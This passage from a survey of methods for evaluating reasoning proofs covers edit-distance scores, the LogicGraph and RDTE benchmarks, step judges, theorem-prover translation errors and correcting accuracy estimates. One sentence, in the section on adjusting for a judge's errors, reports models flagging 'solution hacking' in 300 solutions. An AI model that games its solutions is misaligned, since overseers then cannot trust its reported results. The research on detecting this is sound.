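Suppose another model copies the gold tree, except that it writes i as "when light hits a mirror, the light is absorbed". This doesn't follow from s1 and s2, and h doesn't follow from it. But changing one sentence is a single edit, so the similarity is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. If BLEURT doesn't detect the difference, the invalid proof gets a perfect score on both measures.

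The table below compares these proofs with three other variants. It assumes that the text test works perfectly, so that only equivalent conclusions match.

| Variant of the gold tree | Valid? | Similarity if any sentence can be relabelled | Similarity if leaves keep their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three leaves in one step | Yes | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Narrows light to sunlight before bringing in the mirror | Yes | 0.67 | 0.44 |
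| Adds an unnecessary premise to the first step | Yes | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Leaves out s1 | No | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Has a false intermediate conclusion | No | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The proof with the false conclusion scores higher than all three valid variants. Edit distance measures how much of the graph has changed, which has little to do with whether the argument is still valid. Merging two steps changes several edges without harming the proof, but a single false sentence can invalidate it.

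Other versions of the formula have the same problem. *ReasoningLens* (2026) divides the distance by the combined size of both graphs, which would raise the one-step proof's score to 0.69 and the score of the proof with the false conclusion to 0.94. Its graphs also record only the type of each node and edge, so replacing a true conclusion with a false one of the same type wouldn't lower the score.

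Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, use edit distance without a gold graph. They have a model answer the same question 20 times and compare its reasoning graphs with one another. Replacing a sentence counts as a smaller edit if the new one is similar in meaning. They compare the final conclusions separately, because graphs of similar shape can reach different ones. This measures consistency reasonably well, but a model that makes the same mistake all 20 times can also score as consistent.

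### Generating problems with known proofs

A program that generates a problem can record every proof it builds in. *multiPRover* (Saha, Yadav and Bansal, 2021) trained models to produce all the proofs of a given statement from small artificial sets of facts and rules. At most 13% of the problems in its datasets had more than one proof. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced 900 problems with 2 to 19 proofs each. The paper calls this the first benchmark for this kind of reasoning, though *multiPRover* had already set much the same task.

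*LogicGraph* builds each problem backwards:

1. The program starts with a conclusion, Q, and picks one of seven basic argument forms that could prove it. For example, it might create the premises "P" and "if P, then Q".
2. It treats some of the new premises as conclusions and finds premises for them in the same way, until the proof is long enough.
3. It returns to an intermediate conclusion and builds another route to it. New premises get new symbols unless the program shares them on purpose, which prevents accidental shortcuts.
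4. A language model turns the symbols into a story about, say, a clinical trial, and then into English sentences.
5. A theorem prover, Prover9, checks the result. The program discards the problem if a step doesn't follow, the conclusion is out of reach or the premises contradict each other.

Wu and colleagues count proofs by their premises. A proof is a set of premises, S, that entails the goal, G, and has nothing to spare:

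S ⊢ G, and no smaller subset of S entails G.

In one example, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. Each method relies on a different set of premises, so there are three proofs that she can enter.

Under this definition, merging, splitting or reordering steps doesn't create a new proof. All valid versions of the mirror tree with the same leaves would count as one proof, so none would lose credit for how its steps are arranged. The drawback is that two quite different arguments from the same premises, such as a direct proof and a proof by contradiction, also count as one.

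### Checking the model's proofs

The model receives the premises and the goal and has to write as many distinct proofs as it can. A language model then translates each step into logical notation, and Prover9 checks whether the step follows from the premises it cites. Prover9 also checks that the goal follows from the premises used in the whole proof. These checks don't require a gold proof, so a valid proof isn't rejected for differing from one.

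Wu and colleagues compared human annotators' verdicts with those of the checker and those of language models that judged the proofs directly against a reference.

| Judge | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with a reference | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in thinking mode, with a reference | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with a reference | 86.1% | 83.9% |
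| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with Prover9 | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The first and last rows use the same language model. Using it only to translate, and Prover9 to judge validity, cut its disagreements with the annotators over whole proofs from about 29% to 5%. The annotators were four graduate students who co-wrote the paper, so they weren't independent, but formal validity leaves less room for opinion than everyday validity does.

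The model judges accepted some invalid steps and rejected some valid ones. In one proof, a model concluded that something was controlled because it was operational and had dispensers, but it didn't cite the rule that connects these facts. The judges accepted the step, probably because they filled in the rule themselves. In another, DeepSeek rejected a valid step that combined an "either–or" premise with two "if" premises. Other step judges make similar mistakes.

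### How models did on LogicGraph

Wu and colleagues tested 16 models, though newer models have since overtaken all of them. The table below shows the results for five of the 16. The last two columns give the share of known proofs each model found, first for problems with 2 to 4 proofs and then for problems with 8 or more.

| Model | Problems with at least one valid proof | Share of its proofs that were valid | Known proofs found, 2–4 per problem | Known proofs found, 8 or more per problem |
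|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1% | 90.1% | 70.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 91.2% | 76.9% | 59.4% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking mode | 88.0% | 77.0% | 53.8% | 26.3% |
| o3 | 58.3% | 50.8% | 28.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6% | 9.7% | 8.9% | 4.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro proved the goal at least once in nearly every problem, but it missed about half of the proofs when there were many. Wu and colleagues conclude that models tend to find one route and stop exploring. In one problem, o3 gave several solutions that were all the same proof. Gemini was better at finding broad strategies than at finding every version of each one. It found 79% of the proof families, or groups of proofs that share intermediate steps.

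A model can miss some proofs and still reason validly, though, and most users would want only one sound argument. The share of proofs that were valid is therefore more relevant here, and even Gemini got about one in ten wrong. Its error rate might be lower if it had to give only one proof, because the instruction to find as many as possible encourages weak attempts.

The models' most common errors were conclusions that didn't follow and steps with missing premises. Misreadings of the text were rarer. The models were given the conclusion to prove, and when they failed to produce a valid proof, they often generated an unsupported intermediate conclusion that led to the one they were given.

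### What is lost without expert-written language

*LogicGraph* can recognise any valid proof because its problems are artificial. The text contains every rule needed, and every step has to meet the strict standard. The last step of the full mirror tree would fail because it has a small gap. A test like this can't measure whether a model can identify which gaps a careful reader would accept.

*LogicGraph* also leaves out the kind of vague wording that made the bean plant explanation hard to judge, because its sentences start as formulas with exact meanings. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their problems exclude the ambiguity and probability involved in real reasoning.

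The arguments can also be strange. In one sample problem, if denying a project extension doesn't lead a research team to appeal, one rule implies that the team accepts the ruling and another implies that it doesn't. Together, the rules prove that a denial would lead to an appeal. This proof is valid, but scientists and lawyers are unlikely to explain anything this way. Success on such problems is good evidence that a model can follow formal rules, but weaker evidence that it can explain why a bean plant's seed type doesn't change.

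The checker could be used without the artificial problems, since Prover9 needs the list of known proofs only to count how many a model has found. But expert-written explanations would be harder to translate because their sentences are often ambiguous.

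## Judging each step directly

LogicGraph's checker tests whether each step follows from the premises it cites, and the same approach can work for ordinary sentences. A step judge is a person, model or theorem prover that decides whether a single conclusion follows from a given set of premises. A tree judged this way loses no credit for merging steps, rearranging them or using different facts from the expert's tree.

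This method still needs experts, but they no longer have to write a proof for every question. They label a sample of steps as valid or invalid, and researchers use the labels to test the judge. This works only if the experts agree on the labels.

### The RDTE rubric

In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) blamed vague instructions for much of the disagreement among annotators in earlier data. Annotators only had to say whether the reasoning went wrong, so each decided how large a gap to tolerate. Weir and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric and used it to build RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), a set of labelled steps.

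The rubric comes from informal logic, the study of everyday arguments. Johnson and Blair proposed in 1977 that a good argument has premises that are relevant, acceptable and sufficient. Weir and colleagues added a fourth criterion, redundancy, because a system that searches for proofs wastes time if it proves the same thing twice. Annotators score each criterion from 1 to 5.

| Score | Applies to | What it measures |
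|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Each premise | How much difference the premise makes to the conclusion |
| Acceptability | Each premise | How true the premise is (the annotation guide calls this factuality) |
| Redundancy | Each premise | How much the premise adds to the others, with 5 for entirely new information |
| Sufficiency | The whole step | Whether the premises together are enough to establish the conclusion |

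Over 30 condition checks then limit the sufficiency score. If a premise contradicts the conclusion, the step gets a 1. Any logical error limits the score to 2, and a clearly false or irrelevant premise limits it to 3. If the step omits only common sense that a ten-year-old would supply, it can still get a 4. Weir and colleagues count a step as sufficient if it scores 4 or 5.

Sufficiency in this sense differs slightly from validity. A premise that is false or restates the conclusion lowers the score, but neither flaw makes a step invalid. The rubric also allows some gaps. The faulty mirror step that left out "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" would probably get a 4, because a ten-year-old knows that mirrors are reflective.

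### An example about the Grand Canyon

RDTE has about 1,000 steps, which GPT-4 and ChatGPT proposed when asked to break a hypothesis into two or three premises. Of these, 267 are about ARC science questions and 775 are about HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Four of the paper's authors scored the steps, two per step. They didn't score factuality for HotpotQA, since few people know facts like a minor actor's birth year.

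One of the science questions is which process best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The hypothesis is that erosion best explains it, and the model generated three premises.

| Premise | Factuality | Relevance | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the Grand Canyon's landscape include becoming wider. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
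| The Grand Canyon is a landscape. | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The step got a 2 for sufficiency. All three premises are true, but they show only that erosion can change landscapes, not that it widened this one. Folding, one of the wrong answers, can also change a landscape, so the same argument would support it equally well.

The annotators' note attributes the score of 2 to missing information and a redundant premise. But they gave the third premise a 5 for redundancy, meaning that it was not redundant at all, and marked it down for relevance instead. Even the annotators, who wrote the rubric, found relevance and redundancy hard to keep apart. The confusion doesn't change the verdict here, because the missing information alone would limit the step to a 3.

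The guide also tells annotators to ignore the word "best" in questions like this one. That makes labelling easier, but it means a step can count as sufficient without ruling out the other answers. The WorldTree explanation about thick bark had the same weakness.

### Agreement between annotators

Before they discussed their differences, the RDTE annotators agreed 79% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In two earlier collections of labelled steps, annotators agreed 70% and 61% of the time, with alphas of 0.34 and 0.31.

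The rubric is probably part of the reason for this, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the RDTE annotators had written the checks together while working through examples, and the three collections contain different steps. An alpha of 0.53 is also far from perfect agreement. Whenever one annotator's score counted as sufficient and the other's didn't, they discussed the step and agreed on a label. They attributed most of these disagreements to mistakes, such as overlooking one of the checks.

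Only 27% of the steps were sufficient, while 49% had an irrelevant premise and 36% had a redundant one. Among the steps with factuality scores, 28% had a false premise. Since the rubric penalises all of these faults, more than 27% of the steps may have been valid.

None of the steps that argued for a wrong science answer counted as sufficient, but some of those for wrong HotpotQA answers did, because the annotators ignored whether the premises were true. A step judge that tests only validity will also accept valid steps with false premises, so someone has to check separately whether the leaves of the proof tree are true.

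### GPT-4 and a smaller judge

Weir and colleagues then tested several models, all of them now out of date, against the expert labels. They used a version of the F-score called F0.5, which gives more weight to precision than to recall:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Here, precision is the share of the judge's accepted steps that the experts considered sufficient. Recall is the share of the sufficient steps that the judge accepted.

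| Judge | Precision, science | Recall, science | F0.5, science | F0.5, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the rubric and worked examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 53 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric only | 59 | 57 | 58 | 49 |
| GPT-4 with a simpler prompt from earlier work | 40 | 72 | 44 | 48 |
| ChatGPT with the rubric and worked examples | 31 | 97 | 36 | 35 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-4's labels | 68 | 57 | 66 | 56 |

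A judge that accepted every step would have a precision of about 27% and an F0.5 of about 32, so ChatGPT's scores are barely better than no judgement. GPT-4 was better, but the experts considered 45% of the science steps it accepted to be insufficient.

The best judge was a version of RoBERTa that Weir and colleagues trained on GPT-4's verdicts, a technique called distillation. Though much smaller than GPT-4, it performed better because it was more selective, but it also rejected 43% of the sufficient science steps.

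Weir and colleagues used judges distilled from GPT-4 to filter the steps in a system that builds entailment trees. GPT-4 then scored each tree by its weakest step, and the average score on EntailmentBank's questions rose from 71.6 to 75.2. Because the judges were trained from the same model that scored the trees, some of the gain could reflect GPT-4's biases rather than better reasoning. The share of questions the system answered correctly, which doesn't depend on GPT-4's scores, also rose, from 72.8% to 79.2%.

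### Trained verifiers

The RoBERTa judge is a trained verifier, a model that learns to classify steps from labelled examples. Yang and colleagues had built one in 2022 for their proof-writing system, NLProofS. Their verifier gives each step a score from 0 to 1, and a proof's score is the lowest score of any step in it. When choosing steps, the system averages the verifier's score with the probability assigned to the step by the model that wrote it.

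NLProofS exactly matched the gold tree for 33.3% of questions in the task with distractors, compared with 27.7% for METGEN, the best earlier system. Most of this improvement came from parts of the system other than the verifier. Without the verifier's score, NLProofS still matched 31.9%, a drop of 1.4 points, which is about as large as the normal variation between training runs. The benefit was clearer in the share of valid steps, which rose from 65% to 77% with the verifier-guided search, compared with 43% for Dalvi and colleagues' system.

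A trained verifier is limited by the quality of its examples. Yang and colleagues took their valid examples from gold trees and generated the invalid ones automatically, by removing premises from a gold step, replacing a premise with a distractor, or copying a premise and presenting it as the conclusion. Some of the steps labelled invalid are actually valid. A step stays valid when the removed premise was redundant, and a copied premise follows trivially from itself, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The verifier therefore learned to recognise steps that resemble an annotator's work, which is not exactly the same as recognising valid steps.

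Trained verifiers can also fail on unfamiliar material. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 judges on 1,860 steps from solutions to recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and experts spent over 500 hours labelling the steps. One trained verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on an older, easier test, but 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

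### Prompted model judges

Researchers can also prompt a general-purpose model to judge whether a step is correct. GPT-5 was the best judge that Pandit and colleagues tested, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct steps that the judge accepts (sensitivity) and the share of incorrect steps that it rejects (specificity). Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two rates, so it falls sharply if either is low.

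GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2% and a balanced F1 of 24.7%. These scores correspond to accepting about 98% of the correct steps but rejecting only 14% of the incorrect ones. Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges in general marked nearly every step as correct.

Later models have not always done better. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) used Pandit and colleagues' prompt with GPT-5.4 and got a balanced F1 of 85.3%, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8%. When they used their own, more detailed prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5%. Opus was usually right when it reported an error, but it missed 37.5% of the incorrect steps.

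The more detailed prompt may have lowered some of these scores. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6% with the original prompt, while no open model scored above 69.4% with the new one. Wang and colleagues got better results from a jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b. Each copy listed the errors it found without seeing the others' lists. The copies then either debated their lists or passed them to another model to combine. The jury beat Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each judging alone.

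The models in these tests are no longer the latest, so current judges may do better. Their scores also depend on what counts as an error. In Hard2Verify, a step that relies on an earlier mistake counts as incorrect even if the step itself is valid. This rule matches how olympiads are marked, but it doesn't measure whether each step follows from its premises.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) includes a prompt that is closer to a test of validity, in which Claude Opus 5.5 must find the earliest error in a maths solution. Correct reasoning from an earlier wrong result does not count as an error, and neither does a valid method that differs from the reference solution. But Claude also sees the reference solution and its answer, which could lead it to accept an invalid step whose conclusion appears there.

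Prompted judges make several kinds of mistake, including accepting conclusions that don't follow. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes a test in which models sorted pairs of mathematical sentences into entailment, contradiction and neither. Most models did very well on the first two but struggled with "neither". This is worrying for a step judge because the conclusion of a bad step usually goes beyond its premises without contradicting them.

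A judge can also make the mistake of repairing the argument. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, read cases in which models had accepted flawed olympiad proofs. Some models had repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. Others had invented the missing justification themselves without reporting a gap. Under one of the prompts that helped, the judge tries to repair the proof and rejects it if the repair is more than trivial.

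The six models in that study judged whole proofs with balanced accuracies between 76.6% and 87.7%, but accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A strict step-by-step prompt made GPT-5.2 reject too many correct proofs, which lowered its balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working step by step can miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem. An entailment tree partly avoids this by listing the premises of each step.

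A formal style can also mislead judges. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes flawed proofs that passed because they presented unfamiliar, incorrect mathematics in a rigorous-looking form. As a safeguard, the paper's judge treats each step as unverified until it can derive the step in more detail.

### Mistaking plausibility for validity

Bertolazzi and colleagues, whose 1,280 syllogisms showed that models can confuse truth with validity, also measured the size of this bias. Their measure, the content effect, is the average of two differences in accuracy:

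- For valid arguments, accuracy when the conclusion is true minus accuracy when it is false.
- For invalid arguments, accuracy when the conclusion is false minus accuracy when it is true.

The content effect measures how much a judge's verdict on a step depends on whether the conclusion is true, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348 when it answered immediately and 0.096 when it reasoned in writing first. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 0.213 to 0.014 with the same change.

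For entailment trees, the most relevant cases are invalid arguments with true conclusions, because the hypothesis is always a correct answer. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 32.5% of these arguments as valid when it answered immediately and 13% when it reasoned in writing first. For Qwen3-14B, the rate fell from 9% to 1%. Written reasoning clearly helps, but it may not be enough for every model.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause inside the models. They computed a direction for "valid" in a model's internal space by averaging its internal activity when it labelled arguments valid and subtracting the average when it labelled them invalid. They found a direction for "true" the same way, and the two were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64. Adding the "true" direction to the model's activity could change its label from invalid to valid, so the overlap affects how it labels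 arguments.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a shared task in which systems judge syllogisms and lose points for a content effect, the tendency to judge validity by whether the content is believable. The final score is accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)). Tests of a step judge can likewise include many invalid steps with true conclusions, because a judge tested only on absurd errors may appear much better than it is.

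### Theorem provers and translation errors

A theorem prover works with symbols, so a statement's plausibility doesn't affect its result. Its weak point is the translation from ordinary language into those symbols.

*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a translation that uses both "like" and "likes". A prover treats the two words as unrelated, so it will reject a valid step. Translators can also drop the word "all" or invent a premise, which might make an invalid step provable.

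Some sentences have more than one correct translation. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gives the example "every student read a book", which can mean that they all read the same book or that each read a different one. The paper cites audits in which up to 48% of sentences had several legitimate readings. The prover's verdict can depend on which reading the translator picks.

The most serious error for a step judge is to fix a bad step while translating it. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. They altered valid steps from maths solutions to make them invalid, then had eight models translate both versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. If Lean could prove the translation of an altered step, the model had probably removed the error.

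In one case, changing a 45 to a 51 made a step invalid. The step also assumed that 3<sup>x</sup> = 5. A translator called Kimina changed x from a real number to a whole number, and no whole number satisfies that equation. In strict logic, anything follows from impossible premises, so the invalid step became provable. All four translators trained specifically for this work silently corrected many invalid steps. Those that were best at preserving valid steps also corrected the most invalid ones. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 silently corrected steps much less often.

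*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar pattern in students' proofs. Experts found that the system had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Typically, the student had made a small slip, such as omitting a transpose in a product of matrices, and the translator corrected it. The overall error rate was only 3.5%, but the errors were concentrated in the incorrect steps, which a judge most needs to catch.

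Clark and Katz try to prevent such errors by checking the translation. Their program uses a hand-built English grammar to derive the possible logical readings of a sentence, and it accepts a model's translation only if it is equivalent to one of those readings. On three artificial reasoning tests, the final answers were always correct when every sentence in a problem passed. But this approach produced answers for only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions on the three tests. Coverage would probably be worse for expert explanations, because their sentences are less regular.

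The three kinds of automatic judge therefore need different safeguards.

| Judge | Typical failure | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier | Learns the habits of its training data and does badly on new material | Test it on expert labels from the new subject |
| Prompted model | Accepts a plausible conclusion or fills in a missing premise | Include invalid steps with true conclusions |
| Theorem prover with a translator | Rejects harmless gaps, or accepts a step that the translator has repaired | Have people compare the translations of both valid and invalid steps with the originals |

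### Correcting a matching score by hand

Researchers who already have a matching score can improve it without judging every tree. The simplest way is to read a random sample and report the share that is valid. Dalvi and colleagues' figure of 58% came from such a sample of 50 trees. With so few trees, the 95% confidence interval is wide:

0.58 ± 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) = 0.58 ± 0.14

The true share could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 72%. This range shows that the matching score of about 35% was too low, but it is too wide to distinguish two similar models.

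It is more efficient to read only the trees that don't match, since those that do are nearly always valid. As an invented illustration, suppose a model writes 340 trees and 120 of them match the gold trees exactly. Experts read a random 100 of the other 220 and find that 35 are valid. The calculation is then:

1. The valid share of the sample is 35%, so about 77 of the 220 non-matching trees are valid (0.35 × 220).
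2. Adding the 120 matches gives 197 valid trees.
3. The corrected score is 197/340, or about 58%, compared with a matching score of 35%.

The 95% interval is roughly 52% to 64%. Reading 100 trees drawn from all 340 would give a wider interval, about 48% to 68%, because the verdicts on some of the 100 would already be fairly certain.

This calculation assumes that every match is valid. Checking a small sample of the matches can test that assumption. If one in ten were invalid, the number of valid matches would fall from 120 to 108 and the corrected score to 54%. Long trees are less likely to match, so it makes sense to sample short and long trees separately.

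### Blind double rating

Raters can be biased too. In a blind double rating, two experts judge each step without knowing each other's verdicts, which model wrote the tree, whether the tree matched, or what an automatic judge decided. Including some matching trees in the sample helps, because otherwise the raters know that every tree has already failed a test.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, gives an example of the procedure. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the model judge's. The two experts agreed 77.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58.

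Raw agreement can be misleading when most steps are valid. Suppose two raters each reject 2 of 100 steps, with no overlap. They agree on 96% of the steps but never on an error, and their kappa is about 0. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time about whether steps of legal reasoning were present, but their kappa was only 0.14. A sample with more invalid steps better tests whether raters can recognise them.

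Agreement between people also helps with interpreting a model's score. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) compares a model judge with two experts who marked steps as useful or not. The judge agreed with the experts on 88% of steps, close to the 90% on which the experts agreed with each other. The same comparison can be made when experts mark steps for validity instead of usefulness. After measuring agreement, the raters can discuss the steps they disagreed about, as the RDTE annotators did, or ask a third expert to decide.

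### Adjusting for a judge's errors

An automatic judge can label thousands of steps, but the share it accepts isn't the share that is valid. If its error rates are known, a standard formula can correct the total:

valid share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, Wang and colleagues' figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about 90% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify and rejected 62.5% of the incorrect ones. Experts had marked 58% of the steps as correct, so Opus must have accepted about 68% overall (0.58 × 0.90 + 0.42 × 0.375). Putting that 68% into the formula returns the experts' figure: (0.68 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.58. If Opus accepted 75% of the steps in a new but similar set, the formula would estimate that 71% were correct.

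The correction doesn't work well for a weak judge. GPT-4.1's sensitivity was about 0.98 and its specificity 0.14. If it accepted 90% of a new set of steps, the formula would estimate that 33% were valid. If it accepted 92%, the estimate would be 50%. A two-point change in the acceptance rate moves the estimate by 17 points, so a little noise makes the result useless.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new steps, which may be false if those steps are harder, come from another subject or have a more persuasive style. Each judge also needs its own error rates, because models can judge the same work differently. When Ren and colleagues had three models look for solution hacking in the same 300 solutions, Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%.

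A safer method is to have experts check a random sample of the new steps, because this doesn't assume that the judge's error rates are the same as on another dataset. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of 1,000 steps. Experts read 100 of these and accept 70, while the judge accepted 78 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample was eight points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 steps is 72%.

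Some researchers use such a sample only to decide whether to trust the judge. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an audit in which people review 20% of a model judge's verdicts on proofs. If they disagree with at most a fifth of those, the judge's verdicts stand for the whole dataset. That limit is generous, because a reported accuracy of 60% could really be 40% if all the errors were bad proofs that the judge had accepted. The same sample would also have been enough to correct the reported accuracy.

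## How strong language models have scored

The first scores on expert-written trees date from 2021. Scores from before 2025 are out of date because newer models have overtaken the ones tested, but they still show how much a score depends on the prompt, the matching rules and the gold trees as well as on the model's reasoning.

### From the 2021 baseline to 2024

The largest T5 model that Dalvi and colleagues trained matched the gold tree completely on 35.3% of test questions in Task 1 (gold leaves only), 25.6% in Task 2 (with distractors) and 2.9% in Task 3 (full corpus).

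The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as T5-large, but it scored only 1.8 points higher on Task 1. That difference could easily be due to chance, because with 340 questions the 95% interval around a score of 35% extends about five points either way. The larger model scored 42.8% on the 187 validation questions, partly because Dalvi and colleagues kept the version that did best on them.

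*SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) got higher scores by training T5-large in two stages. The model first learned single steps from the gold trees, then built whole trees and learned from the points its steps earned (reinforcement learning). A step earned 1 point if its conclusion rested on exactly the same leaves as a conclusion in the gold tree, lost half a point if the finished tree didn't use it, and lost a full point otherwise.

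The table below gives Overall AllCorrect scores. FAME is the 2023 system from Hong and colleagues.

| System | Year | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 2021 | 35.3% | 25.6% | 2.9% |
| T5-large | 2021 | 33.5% | 20.9% | 2.4% |
| METGEN | 2022 | 37.0% | 28.0% | 8.6% |
| NLProofS | 2022 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 6.9% |
| FAME | 2023 | – | – | 11.9% |
| SEER | 2024 | 40.6% | 34.7% | 12.9% |
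| GPT-4, best of three prompts | 2024 | – | – | 11.0% |

The best score on Task 1 rose by about five points in three years. Scores on Task 3 rose more, but FAME and SEER used a newer retriever than the 2021 baseline, so some of that gain came from better search.

### GPT-4 on the full-corpus task

Chen and colleagues tested gpt-4-1106-preview, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, with three kinds of prompt. The model scored 10.8% with chain-of-thought prompting, in which it explains its reasoning and then writes the proof. It scored 10.5% with ReAct, which splits this into two queries, one for the thought and one for the proof. It scored 11.0% with Tree of Thoughts, in which it proposes five possible next steps and then votes for the best.

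SEER's 1.9-point lead over the best of these is six or seven trees out of 340, which could easily be chance. The small model overtook GPT-4 only after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for producing trees similar to the gold trees. Without that training, SEER scored 9.1%, less than GPT-4 scored after seeing three worked examples.

The prompts also put GPT-4 at a disadvantage by stating that each step uses two sentences. If GPT-4 followed this instruction, then like METGEN it couldn't match the 26% of test trees that contain a step with more than two. SEER could use any number of sentences in a step.

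Retrieval limited both systems. Chen and colleagues found that 58% of SEER's wrong trees on this task lacked a gold leaf because the retriever had missed it. Since 87% of SEER's trees were wrong, the retriever must have missed at least one gold leaf for about half of all questions. If GPT-4 received the same sentences, it could have scored at most about 50%.

The detailed scores suggest that GPT-4 scored low mainly because it chose different leaves from the annotator, whereas earlier models often arranged the right leaves in a different but valid way. With Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 chose exactly the gold leaves for 12.0% of the questions and matched the whole tree for 11.0%, so once it had the right leaves, it nearly always arranged them as the annotator had. Most of these cases probably involved small trees, which leave little room for rearrangement.

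GPT-4 therefore lost most of its credit because it used different leaves from the gold trees. Some replaced facts that the retriever had missed, and others were presumably bad choices. A few may have supported valid proofs that the gold trees don't contain, but Chen and colleagues don't report checking GPT-4's trees by hand.

### Right answers with graphs that don't match

Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on 50 random questions from each of four parts of STREET, Ribeiro and colleagues' benchmark of reasoning graphs. Chen's team reported the best result from the three prompts and compared it with SEER's.

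| Problems | GPT-4, right answers | GPT-4, matching graphs | SEER, right answers | SEER, matching graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in a toy world (SCONE) | 66% | 32% | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 94% | 10% | 21.4% | 13.4% |
| Algebra word problems (AQUA-RAT) | 78% | 4% | 37.6% | 8.1% |
| Law school logic puzzles (AR-LSAT) | 32% | 2% | 33.5% | 7.2% |

On school arithmetic, GPT-4 answered 47 of the 50 questions correctly, but only five of its graphs matched the reference graphs. SEER answered far fewer questions correctly, but about 63% of its correct answers had a matching graph, compared with about 11% of GPT-4's.

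Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low graph scores to hallucination, meaning the model made things up while reasoning. They cite a general survey of hallucination in large models as evidence. GPT-4 may instead have reasoned validly but written its proofs differently from the annotators.

The arithmetic results fit the second explanation better. Answers to these problems can be any number, so a model that made up its intermediate steps would rarely reach the right one by luck. It could answer 94% of the problems correctly only if it had memorized the answers or if its mistakes almost never changed the final answer.

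Hallucination is more plausible on the logic puzzles. GPT-4 got 16 of 50 right, and guessing would get about 10, since each puzzle has five options. GPT-4 may therefore have reached many of its correct answers without a sound argument.

STREET's matching is also very strict about arithmetic. For example, "60% of 30 is 18" wouldn't match a gold step written as "30 × 0.6 = 18".

Requiring a perfect graph match made a large difference for GPT-3, an older model. Ribeiro and colleagues gave it up to five worked examples, and it got 34.8% of the arithmetic answers right, but only 0.7% of its graphs matched perfectly. Its average graph similarity was 16.0%, counting wrong answers as 0. Among its right answers, the average similarity was therefore about 46%, but only about 2% had a perfect match.

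### Mistakes in the gold graphs

A model can also fail to match the gold graph because that graph is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues' appendix includes sample graphs from their data, and those for the two kinds of maths problem and the logic puzzles all contain errors.

In the arithmetic example, Adam is 8, Tom is 12, and the question is when their ages will add up to 44. The gold solution establishes that their combined age is 20, that it rises by 2 each year, and that it must rise by 24 in total. Dividing 24 by 2 gives 12 years. This solution is correct, but its last step cites only the 24, and no step cites the yearly rise of 2. A model that cited both premises, as Ribeiro and colleagues' own guidelines require, would not match the gold solution.

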